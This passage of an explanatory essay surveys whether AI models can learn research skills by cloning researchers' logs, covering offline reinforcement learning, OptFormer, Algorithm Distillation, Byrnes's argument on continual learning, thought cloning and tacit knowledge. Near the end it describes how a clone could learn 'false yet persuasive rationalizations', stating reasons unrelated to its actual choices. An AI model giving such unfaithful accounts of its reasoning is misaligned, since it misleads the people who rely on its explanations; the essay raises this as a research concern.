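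- In the second, a researcher audits the whole dataset for ten days, finds the same file and deletes it. The model works, and her total is 10.

Filtered cloning would copy the ten-day audit. Offline reinforcement learning works backward from the end and assigns 20 points to deleting the file once someone has found it. Inspecting the data is then worth −0.5 + 20 = 19.5 points, compared with 10 for the audit. The model learns to inspect the data and then delete the file, although neither researcher did both.

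For this to work, the method must detect that both projects reached the same situation. This is easy on a game board but harder when two research projects use different code and different names for everything. The method must also avoid favouring options with few or no recorded outcomes, which is the selective-labels problem again. Kumar and colleagues study a version that subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each choice, and the penalty is smaller for choices with more examples in the log.

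They compare it with cloning using a number C*, the largest factor by which the best policy would make some choice more often than the log does. A log from a perfect expert has C* = 1. Assuming that a project's total payoff is at most 1, their upper bound on the clone's shortfall includes the term

(C* − 1) × T / 2

where T is the effective length of the project. More data doesn't shrink this term, because the clone keeps copying the demonstrator's bad choices. Every term in the bound for offline reinforcement learning does shrink, although it can take four times as much data to halve the largest one. The guarantee requires C* to be finite, which is the overlap condition again.

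If the data come from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over cloning. It can do better when only a few decisions matter. For example, a robot can approach an object from many directions, but it has to close its grip correctly. Rewards help a model learn which approaches are good enough, while a clone is trained to match the exact one the expert used. Research is arguably similar, since many settings make little difference but a leak of test data can ruin an experiment.

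Kumar and colleagues' experiments support the theory, with some qualifications. They trained simulated robot arms on successful scripted demonstrations and then on an equal amount of data from a noisier script that included failures. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, untuned | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
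| Open a drawer and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The failures were useful because the model could learn from them what to avoid and how to recover. This is encouraging for learning from research logs, which contain plenty of failures. But offline reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from people. In four tasks with a simulated hand, tuned offline reinforcement learning clearly beat cloning in one, by 78% to 71%, and lost in another, by 79% to 86%. The two methods were almost level in the third task, and both failed completely in the fourth. Without careful tuning, offline reinforcement learning often did worse than cloning.

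### Cloning Google's tuning records

The closest thing to a large test of cloning experiment logs comes from hyperparameter optimisation, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. A tuning program proposes settings, someone runs the experiment, and the program uses the result to propose the next ones. *OptFormer* (Chen and Song, 2022) reports that Google had used its tuning service, Vizier, more than 10 million times in five years.

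In the same year, Chen, Song and colleagues described a model called OptFormer in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*. They trained it on about 750,000 of Google's tuning records, averaging 300 trials each, and on millions of records they generated from public test problems.

OptFormer is trained on records written out as text. Each record begins with a description of the problem, the measure to improve, the name of the tuning algorithm if known, and the allowed range of each setting. The trials follow in order, each with its settings and result as whole numbers from 0 to 999. For example, if the learning rate can range from 0.000001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, a rate of 0.0021 becomes 831. The worst result in the record becomes 0 and the best becomes 999. OptFormer learns to predict both the next settings, which is cloning, and the result they will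 produce.

Google's records didn't reliably identify the algorithm behind each trial, so Chen, Song and colleagues tested OptFormer's copying on records generated by seven known algorithms. Changing only the algorithm's name in the description made OptFormer switch from one to another. After 100 trials, its average results and their spread closely matched those of most of the originals. It copied Vizier's own algorithm, the most complicated of the seven, slightly less well on one of the test problems.

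Chen and colleagues accept that cloning alone can at best equal the original algorithm. When they ran OptFormer as a tuner, the plain clone did worse than Vizier. They then had the clone propose 100 candidates for each trial and used its own predictions to choose the one with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far. A worse result counts as zero, because it uses up only one run and the tuner can still use its earlier settings. If the best accuracy so far is 80%, a candidate certain to reach 81% has an expected improvement of one percentage point. A candidate with a 20% chance of reaching 90%, and which otherwise gets 70%, has an expected improvement of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the rule picks it.

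With this rule, OptFormer beat all the rival methods, including Vizier, on both the problems based on Google's data and the public ones. It still performed well when some test runs needed histories up to about twice as long as those in training. The clone remained useful because it supplied sensible candidates, from which the rule picked the best by predicting their results. When Chen and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the clone's 100 candidates with random ones, OptFormer did worse.

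This was an unusually favourable case. The demonstrators were programs that based their choices on the recorded history, so no unrecorded conversations influenced them. Every trial had a numerical result, and the records included many different choices on similar problems. People had already decided what to train, which settings to vary and what to measure, and OptFormer received those decisions in the description. Making them takes much of a researcher's judgment.

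Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, have since repeated the copying part with public data. They ran six tuning algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 problems, producing 557,100 records of 100 trials each. Their largest model, with 80 million parameters, often came close to the original algorithms, even on some problems with unfamiliar settings. It matched them less well on unfamiliar mathematical test functions. Larger models and more data made the copies more accurate, but Klein and colleagues say that the models can't outperform the original algorithms without further training.

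A clone could do better than those it copies by picking the right algorithm for each problem, since an algorithm that tunes machine learning models well can do badly on mathematical functions. But every algorithm ran equally often on every problem, so the number of records doesn't show which algorithm suits which problem. In Abreu and colleagues' terms, gₐ and g_b are always equal, so skill selection can't work. A model has to learn which algorithm to pick from the results instead.

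### Going beyond the log

Google DeepMind's programs for the board game Go are the classic example of moving beyond human records. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started with a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then improved the network by playing it against earlier versions of itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself.

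DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Better prediction also went with worse play among de Haan and colleagues' Pong clones.

AlphaGo Zero could improve this way because a game of Go ends quickly with a clear winner, and it played millions of them. The robotic chemist in Liverpool, at 86 experiments a day, would take about 32 years to produce a million results. Small training runs are quicker, and cloning could reduce the number needed by starting the model with sensible options. Gong and colleagues also added reinforcement learning after cloning, but how far that can take a model beyond the researchers it copies depends on whether it is rewarded for good results or for matching the recorded choices.

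## Can copying records of learning teach a model to keep learning?

Researchers get better at their work, so a long log doesn't show one fixed way of choosing. In her first year, the researcher from the loss-spike project might inspect the data at 20% of spikes and lower the learning rate at the rest. By her third year, after finding several corrupted files, she might inspect the data at 70%. If the log contains equally many spikes from both years, a clone given only the current spike will learn to inspect 45% of the time, which matches neither year. A clone also given her earlier spikes and their outcomes could predict the change.

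Such a clone might also learn to change in the same way. This ability would be the most valuable thing to copy, since taste, according to Nanda, is mostly learned. Gaps in the logs would also matter less, because the clone could fill them from its own results.

The difficulty is where the new learning would be stored. Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed afterwards. Anything the model then reads affects only its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text in its context window. When a model improves at a task from examples in that window, researchers call it in-context learning. According to de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, this fits the mathematical definition of learning, but the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given.

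### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks activations can't hold nearly enough. He makes the case in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a LessWrong post from March 2026. His main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. It starts with random weights, and an update rule keeps adjusting them so that its moves improve. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the program's moves as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then fixed and it plays on alone. His argument runs as follows:

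1. The demonstrator learns by changing its weights, over millions of steps that build on one another.
2. The clone's weights don't change once cloning ends.
3. To go on learning as the demonstrator would, the clone must therefore reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations.
4. A transformer can't do that in practice, so the clone won't keep improving.

The first two premises describe the set-up and the third follows from them, so the dispute is about the fourth. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program, including the deep Q network with its update rule, and settle on the right one. But cloning with a transformer finds only the transformer that best fits the record, and he doesn't expect that transformer to contain a second, quite different learning algorithm. He thinks the only practical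 way to learn the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, and a laboratory that does so is running the original algorithm instead of a clone.

He also accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. A language model can imitate a person who has just spent a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he doubts that it can imitate the month of study, at least in a way that would carry over to imitating someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

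### Reading about linear algebra for the first time

In the comments, Byrnes imagines a language model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with everything related to linear algebra carefully removed. Developers then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it reasoned.

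His explanation starts with how a transformer produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and information never flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A modern model has these ideas in its weights, so it can start from them. The model in the thought experiment would have to build them all from nothing for every token, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

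A student with the same textbooks would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and by the end she would understand sentences that had meant nothing to her before. Byrnes thinks her notes matter much less than this change. If she could send them back to herself at the start of the course, she would still have to spend that time learning.

Byrnes thinks it wouldn't help even to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century founders of linear algebra, to the training data. This bears directly on research logs, which are also records of work in progress. Training on Cayley's notes would teach a model to use matrices, but Byrnes would not expect it to learn Cayley's ability to develop the next subject.

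### Could written notes replace changes to the weights?

One commenter replied that writing lets a model perform more sequential steps than it has layers. The last layer's output becomes a token, which the first layer takes as input on the next pass. A model with 100 layers performs 100 sequential steps for one token, but up to 100,000 while writing a 1,000-token note. It could work out what a matrix is, write down a good explanation and build on it later. The stored activations for the note would then work much like updated weights.

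Byrnes answered that a note only adds more text to the textbook. The model still reads all of it with the same weights and must understand it well enough in one pass to write the next useful token. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model never trained on linear algebra. The commenter thinks such a text might exist for a near-future model. Another commenter pointed out that everything the last layer has computed must be reduced to a single token before the first layer can use it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits.

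The same commenter who defended notes suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes suited to its own use. The model might learn to invent helpful analogies, notice when an explanation isn't working and look for a better one. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, that ordinary pretraining may not produce the skill, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get it. Even if the suggestion is right, it doesn't show that pure cloning can teach a model to keep learning, because the skill would come from practice and rewards.

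The commenter's other reply, the most relevant to machine learning research, is that much of this research may need few new concepts because statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already supply most of them. Byrnes makes a similar point when someone objects that his argument would once have ruled out models that do eight hours of programming. He says a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew, which he wouldn't call learning.

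On this account, how much the researcher's thinking changes matters more than how long the project lasts. A clone can write down a one-sentence lesson, such as "When a spike comes back at the same file, read the file," and use it next time. But what a researcher learns over years of developing a new theory of training might not fit into notes of any length.

A laboratory could also let a model work for a few months and then train the next version on its best results. Byrnes agrees that this changes the weights, but the learning comes from the training program, not from imitation. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could acquire new concepts this way. When a commenter cited a recent AI mathematics system as evidence that they could, he noted that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs, and most research has no comparable check.

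### Cloning an algorithm while it learns

In some experiments, a model trained to copy a learner's actions did become able to learn. The best known example is Algorithm Distillation, which uses ordinary behavior cloning. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of small tasks and saved each complete history, from first attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the actions, observations and rewards before it.

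The objective is the same as in the first section, but hₜ now covers several earlier attempts at the task and their results. The demonstrator's tenth attempt is usually a little better than its ninth, so a clone can predict the tenth accurately only by working out how the demonstrator improves.

One task, called Dark Room, uses a grid of 9 × 9 squares. The agent knows its own position but not the goal's, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. After 20 steps it returns to the centre and tries again, with the goal in the same place. In a harder task the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of positions. A third task uses camera images of a three-dimensional maze.

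The clone learned in every environment without any change to its weights. In the key-and-door task it scored close to the maximum, although fewer than 2,000 of the combinations had appeared in training. It matched a rival method trained directly for a billion steps on the grid tasks, and came within 13% of it in the maze.

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same transformer on expert play alone, and it failed to learn in most settings. The experts already knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, so their records contained no searching. Similarly, the researcher who knew about the data bug left no examples of inspecting the data. A log that starts before the demonstrator knows the solution avoids much of this problem, which is a good reason to keep records of the early, confused part of a research project as well as the tidy end.

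In two further tests, the clone needed a context window covering two to four attempts to learn a near-optimal method, though the first signs of learning appeared at about one attempt. It also needed variety in its training records. In the key-and-door task, clones trained on 18 combinations or fewer learned nothing on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

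The clone could even learn faster than the algorithm it copied. When Laskin and colleagues trained it on only every tenth attempt, cutting each history from 2,000 attempts to 200, it improved more with each attempt than the original did. But the original algorithms reached slightly higher final scores.

### Learning a solution or learning to learn

Byrnes is skeptical of the result. He says work of this kind rarely shows whether a clone has picked up its teacher's way of learning or just how to solve the tasks. Discussing a similar experiment, he compares the clone to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then copies the winning strategy and succeeds on the second try. The watcher has learned to beat that opponent but hasn't become a better learner.

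This objection applies to Dark Room. Each attempt can reach at most 20 new squares, so a systematic search covers the room in as few as four attempts. A clone that had learned only to try unvisited squares and return to any square that gave a reward would look like a good learner, but it would be useless on any problem other than finding a spot in a room.

Laskin and colleagues have one result that is harder to explain away. They trained a clone on records of the Upper Confidence Bound rule, which favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The clone had 100 tries with ten options. The rewards were under odd-numbered options 95% of the time in training, and under even-numbered ones 95% of the time in the test. The clone did nearly as well as the original rule, so it hadn't merely memorised which options tend to give rewards. It seems to have learned a real learning rule,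 but a very small one that needs only a count and an average for each option, or 20 numbers in total. Activations can easily hold that many, so the result doesn't conflict with Byrnes's claim about learners that change a whole network.

Byrnes proposes a more decisive test. Developers would stop recording the teacher well before it reached its best play, train a clone on these unfinished histories, and then let the clone keep running. If the clone had learned how to learn, it would keep improving past the level it saw in the recordings, as the teacher would have. Laskin and colleagues instead ran their algorithms until they stopped improving, so their main results can't show whether a clone would do this. One commenter thought a clone in a later paper had passed such a test, because a graph showed it far ahead of its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the training data included later, better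 play by the teacher that the graph left out, and the commenter agreed that they had misread it.

A research version would train a clone on only the first two years of many researchers' logs. The clone would then run projects for more than two years, and its developers would check whether it picked up good habits that the researchers developed only in later years.

### Predicting the best action

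Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the best action for a task instead of copying a record of learning. The model, called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, is given a set of past tries on the task and their results. The developers know the best action for each training task because they made up the tasks.

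This produces sensible exploration, although the model is not explicitly trained to explore. Suppose a laboratory has two remedies for loss spikes, A and B. On half its datasets A works 80% of the time and B 40%, and on the other half these rates are reversed. If A fails once on a new dataset, multiplying each remedy's starting chance of being the better one by the chance of that failure gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for B, so A is the better remedy with probability 25%. A well-trained model will predict A with that probability. If it acts by sampling from its predictions, it will try B three times out of four and A again otherwise. If B then works, the probability that A is better falls to 14%. The model therefore explores while it is uncertain and explores less as results make it more certain. Statisticians call this posterior sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that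 their model is equivalent to it under certain conditions.

At least in their simplest test, Lee and colleagues generate the past tries at random, so the choice of an action carries no information about which action is best. This avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

That test used five options with unreliable payoffs and up to 500 tries. The model explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose. When it had to choose an option using only a fixed set of past tries, it clearly beat the rule of picking the highest average, because a lucky result can make a rarely tried option look best. In another test, the payoffs followed a hidden pattern that linked the options. The algorithm that generated the past tries ignored this pattern, but the model learned to exploit it and performed like a specialised algorithm. Lee and colleagues also prove that their model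 can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data.

A model trained by prediction alone can become a better learner than the source of its data, but its training requires the best action as a label, which research logs lack. When the best action is unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a good learning algorithm on each training task. In research, this would mean trying every remedy many times on thousands of datasets. If the laboratory used the researcher's choices as labels instead, it would be doing ordinary cloning.

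### How far these tasks are from research

| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer, five-option test | Research logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 to 50 steps per attempt in the grids and maze | Up to 500 single choices | Often dozens of decisions, each with code, results and notes |
| What differs between tasks | Mainly where the goals are | How well each option pays | The question, the options and the measure of success |
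| Tries at the same task | 160 to 1,000 attempts in the grid and maze tests | Up to 500 | Usually one project |
| Training records | 2,000 to 4,000 histories in the main tests | As many as the simulator can produce | 599 usable histories in Gong and colleagues' dataset |
| Best action known in training | Not needed | Yes | Rarely |

Length may be the easiest gap to close. Laskin and colleagues name long tasks as their method's main limitation, but their transformer had only four layers. If each research decision came with 5,000 tokens of code and results, a project of 50 decisions would take 250,000 tokens. Four projects would take a million, though a whole career would still be far too long.

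A harder problem is that the clones in these experiments improved by repeating the same task, while a researcher has to carry lessons from one project to a different one. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general theory of training transformers to reproduce learning algorithms, with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as a special case, but it doesn't cover learning across different projects either, because it assumes that all tasks have the same length and the same sets of situations, actions and rewards.

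The need for variety may be the most serious gap. The 1,212 key-and-door tasks that gave good results were about 18% of all possible combinations, and nobody can collect logs of 18% of all research problems. Good coverage is much more realistic in a narrow area such as loss spikes or hyperparameter tuning, where OptFormer had hundreds of thousands of records. In such an area, a clone could plausibly learn to drop a remedy that has failed twice, provided its input includes the results.

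### Models that have never read about computers

Something close to Byrnes's thought experiment is now possible, because several groups have trained language models only on old text. Asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past isn't enough, because this doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). The same paper describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that is one of the largest of these historical models. Its developers trained it on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They avoided using modern AI systems to convert the scanned pages to text, since those systems can insert present-day facts into old documents.

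Talkie's training text contains nothing about digital computers, so its developers tested whether it could learn to program from examples in its context window. They showed historical models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. *Introducing talkie* reports that the models produced some correct programs but did much worse than models trained on web text, which includes code.

This gives both sides some support, because the models did something useful with a subject missing from their weights but did it badly. However, a model can get a short program right by closely following an example, which takes much less than understanding many new concepts that build on each other. The test also can't include a textbook, because the context window holds 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages of a book, according to the model's information page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*. Nor could Talkie be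 used to test learning linear algebra as a new subject, since linear algebra was well established by 1930.

*In-Context Algebra* studies transformers trained on symbols with no fixed meaning. The models read facts about groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members, such as adding hours on a clock face. The symbols stand for different members in each sequence, so a model has to work out what each one means from the other facts. The models were almost perfect on new sequences from familiar kinds of group, and they generalised to some groups they hadn't seen. This shows that a transformer can learn what unfamiliar symbols mean from context. But these models had trained on a great many such puzzles, so the general idea of a group was probably already in their weights, and they only had to work out what the symbols meant in each new puzzle.

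A fairer test of Byrnes's prediction would use a historical model with a context window long enough for a full textbook on computing. One copy would read the book in its window, with no limit on notes, and another would train on the book. Both would then answer questions that go beyond the book. If the first copy did about as well as the second, reading and note-taking could substitute for changing the weights. If it did much worse, especially if the gap widened with each chapter that built on earlier ones, the result would strongly support Byrnes's prediction.

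The developers would first have to make sure that no writing about computing had leaked into the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows one way to check. It tests historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff date as a sign of a leak.

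## Does it help to record the reasons as well as the actions?

If a log of choices and results leaves out too much, a laboratory could also record the researcher's reason for each choice and train the clone to write a reason before it acts. At entry 2 of the loss-spike project, the clone would write something like "the learning rate is probably too high, and lowering it is easy to try", then lower the rate. Recorded reasons have helped a great deal in experiments with mazes and simulated robots, where a program supplied the reasons, but researchers may not be able to supply reasons as good.

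### Copying the search behind a move

The expert in a simulation is often a search program, and ordinary cloning records its moves but not the steps it took to choose them. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained clones on those steps too. In their maze experiment, the expert program searches outward from the agent's square, marking each square it reaches with the move that led there. When it reaches the goal, it traces the route back to find the first move. Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the marked maze after each step of the search, then trained a network to predict each snapshot from the one before. In a new maze, the clone generates its own snapshots and takes its move from the last one.

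The procedure clone reached 100% accuracy in mazes it had never seen. A clone trained only on the moves solved nearly all of its training mazes but scored 0% in the larger unseen mazes, so it had apparently memorised routes. Yang and colleagues also trained a clone to predict the search as a side task, without using that prediction to choose its move. This helped in small mazes, but in large ones, learning the expert's reasoning helped only when the clone used it to choose its moves.

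In another task, two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The expert program had access to the exact position of every object, while the clone had only camera images and the positions of its arms. The clone first predicted the expert's target point, then the movement. It got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

### Copying thoughts in words

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used reasons written in English. Their agent moves through a grid of nine rooms, following instructions to find objects, open doors and carry things around. A hand-written program solved a million of these missions, and fixed rules translated its current plan into short thoughts such as "open red door to explore". One part of the agent learns to write the thought, and another learns to choose the action after reading it. If zₜ is the recorded thought at step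 t, training maximises

Σ [2 log π(zₜ | hₜ) + log π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)]

The first term in Hu and Clune's training objective rewards the clone for producing the recorded thought, and they gave it twice the weight of the second. The second term is the ordinary cloning objective, except that the clone also sees the thought.

The agent learned faster than a plain clone and performed better by the end of training. It also beat a nearly identical network trained without the recorded thoughts, so extra capacity doesn't explain the result. Its advantage grew as the missions became less like those in training, which is the most encouraging finding here for research. Training missions took about 84 steps on average, while the longest test missions took more than 425. When Hu and Clune gave the agent the solver's own thoughts, it performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, so most of its remaining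 failures came from thinking of the wrong plan.

An early version of the agent kept switching between wrong plans without trying anything new. It had always received perfect thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the recorded thoughts with the agent's own during training. An agent trained on a research log could have the same problem if the log's author had deleted her mistaken ideas.

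### Why these reasons were unusually good

In both experiments, a program's reasons produced its actions, and the researchers could extract those reasons directly from the program. The clone could also infer most of the reasons from its inputs, because camera images show roughly where the particles are and the search needs only a map of the maze.

A researcher's reason may instead depend on hidden information, such as the colleague's warning in the data-bug example. Suppose her log now includes the reason "a colleague told me this dataset has a bug". The best clone would write that sentence at 45% of spikes, as often as she did, and then drop the run. It would be wrong as often as before, but it would cite a warning that nobody gave. The recorded reason helps only if the clone also receives the colleague's warnings as they arrive.

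### Guessing the reasons from finished work

Most existing logs contain few reasons, but a language model could try to fill them in. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical web pages in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, which treats a text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write out the background knowledge and reasoning each passage seemed to rest on. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the passages together with these inferred thoughts. It solved 25.4% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the passages alone.

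They also had the model write its own thoughts, after a start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage x, it proposes four candidate thoughts and gives each candidate z the weight

w = p(z, x) / q(z | x)

The numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, so it is higher for simple thoughts that make the passage likely. The denominator is the probability that the model would propose the thought after reading the passage. Dividing by it keeps obvious suggestions from being chosen merely because they come up often. The model then draws one candidate in proportion to the weights, so if two candidates had weights of 3 and 1, it would have a 75% chance of drawing the first. Training on the chosen thoughts improved the model, which then wrote better thoughts, and the gains continued for at least three rounds.

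The same method could add reasons to old research logs, but I expect it to work less well there. A missing step in a proof has to make the next line follow, so a plausible step is often the right one. Entry 2, however, has several plausible reasons. The researcher may have thought the rate was too high, or she may have had results due on Friday, and the method couldn't determine which one it was. It would produce reasons that researchers commonly have at such moments, which could still be useful training material.

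### Cloning the work of annotation

Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, tested a kind of record between a bare list of choices and a list with reasons. Annotators mark features in scientific data, for example by tracing a nerve cell through a stack of microscope images. Most automated systems learn only from the finished marks. Chandok and Park instead cloned the whole process, including looking around, checking and undoing mistakes, as screenshots and clicks without reasons. They disclose that they are affiliated with a company that develops annotation models.

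They invented nine tasks and wrote a program to act as the annotator. They had it make errors in 10–30% of its placements, depending on the task, and then correct them. On one task they compared the program with four people, and its mix of actions was within the human range.

A model trained on that task learned the buttons first, then where to place marks, and only later when to undo a mistake. It made errors in 1.0% of its placements, although the training data had errors in 9.2%. The model therefore rarely needed to undo anything, but when Chandok and Park put it in a situation where a mistake had already happened, it chose to undo the mistake almost every time.

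Chandok and Park then trained models of 25 million to 320 million parameters on all nine tasks. A model ten times larger needed about a third as much data. But among models with the same training loss, the smaller ones were slightly better at deciding when to undo, move on or finish, while model size made no difference to placing marks. They suspect that small models have to learn general rules because they lack the capacity to memorise surface patterns. They saw this difference only in the range they tested, which is tiny by current standards. Still, the result shows that two clones can predict the record equally well but make different decisions.

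Skills transferred to a tenth task, but only with more training. A pretrained model reached 76.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 examples, but scored 0% when it only saw examples in its context window. A model trained from scratch on 7,800 examples also scored 0%. Fine-tuned models also traced real nerve cells with 95.1% accuracy in human brain tissue and 89.4% in a worm.

Chandok and Park looked for a general signal of error in the model's internal activity by training a simple detector on it. They measured how often the detector scored a mistake higher than a correct action, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector trained on eight tasks averaged 0.71 on the ninth, so the model represented mistakes in similar ways across tasks. The exception, at 0.29, was a task in which the annotator rotates an object and then names its type. Mistakes in this task are wrong classifications, while those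 in the other tasks are mostly misplaced marks. The model's activity on this task also contained the right answer, but the model often failed to click on it.

Errors in choosing experiments are more like a wrong classification than a misplaced mark. Annotators can also usually see the correct answer on the screen and easily undo a mistake, while researchers can rarely do either. The study is good evidence that cloning can teach a workflow, including its checks and corrections, but the virtual annotator had no research judgment to copy.

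Recording researchers in similar detail has barely begun. Le's *ScholaWrite2.0* describes a pilot in which three researchers each recorded two sessions of one to two hours and later wrote about their goals and difficulties. The plan is to label what they did, why they did it and how it served the project. Someone else's label for a researcher's reason is still a guess, though the researcher's own notes should make it more accurate.

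### Knowledge that experts don't write down

Researchers may be unable to state everything they know. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists use "tacit knowledge", which they can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example among laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned it or hired someone from it. In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he explained one missing detail, which was that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to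 be short. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire was too long and the laser didn't work.

The builders couldn't have written complete instructions, because they didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory told others that the electrodes needed a precise mathematical shape. Another group shaped them roughly with a file, a third used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One builder added wires to make the electric field less even. The wires helped, but not for the reason he had in mind, and he ended up with four theories that contradicted each other. A clone trained on his notes would have learned to add the wires, but also his mistaken reason for adding them.

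However, scientists also withheld some information deliberately. Collins found that competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but didn't volunteer information, and that some early articles were written mainly to claim priority. Some knowledge, such as the length of the wire, becomes easy to state once somebody notices it, but noticing it can take a long time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals, and he blames unshared tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

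In machine learning, code and settings files record a training run far more completely than a circuit diagram records a laser, so the log probably includes the kind of detail that the diagram leaves out, such as the wire. But it may still omit what the researcher noticed in a loss curve and why it bothered her.

### Reasons that people get wrong

A researcher may also give a clear, sincere reason that is false. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several experiments in which people did this. In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

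They also discuss a 1931 experiment that is closer to research. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, the experimenter casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen a useless hint, in which the experimenter twirled a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

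Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about what is plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing them directly. People's reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If a researcher restarts a run because the loss jumped from 3.4 to 5.1, she can probably say why. She is less likely to know that she picked an experiment because it was at the top of her list, or because someone mentioned the topic at lunch.

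These experiments can't show how often people give wrong reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken. Even so, their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with two more optimistic psychologists, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of evidence when combined with other data. In a research log, the other data could include which files the researcher opened before she decided.

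Hindsight makes recorded reasons even less reliable. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in a 1963 talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work they describe. The laser builder could have published his latest theory as the reason for adding the wires, and readers would have had no way to tell that it wasn't his original reason. Recording reasons in advance avoids this problem, but it doesn't prevent the kind of mistake the shoppers made.

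A clone of those shoppers would learn to choose the pair on the right and then praise its quality. It could get the highest possible score on Hu and Clune's objective by predicting both the choices and the explanations perfectly, even though its stated reasons would have nothing to do with its choices. Hu and Clune warn that agents could pick up "false yet persuasive rationalizations" from people.

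### Learning how reasons sound

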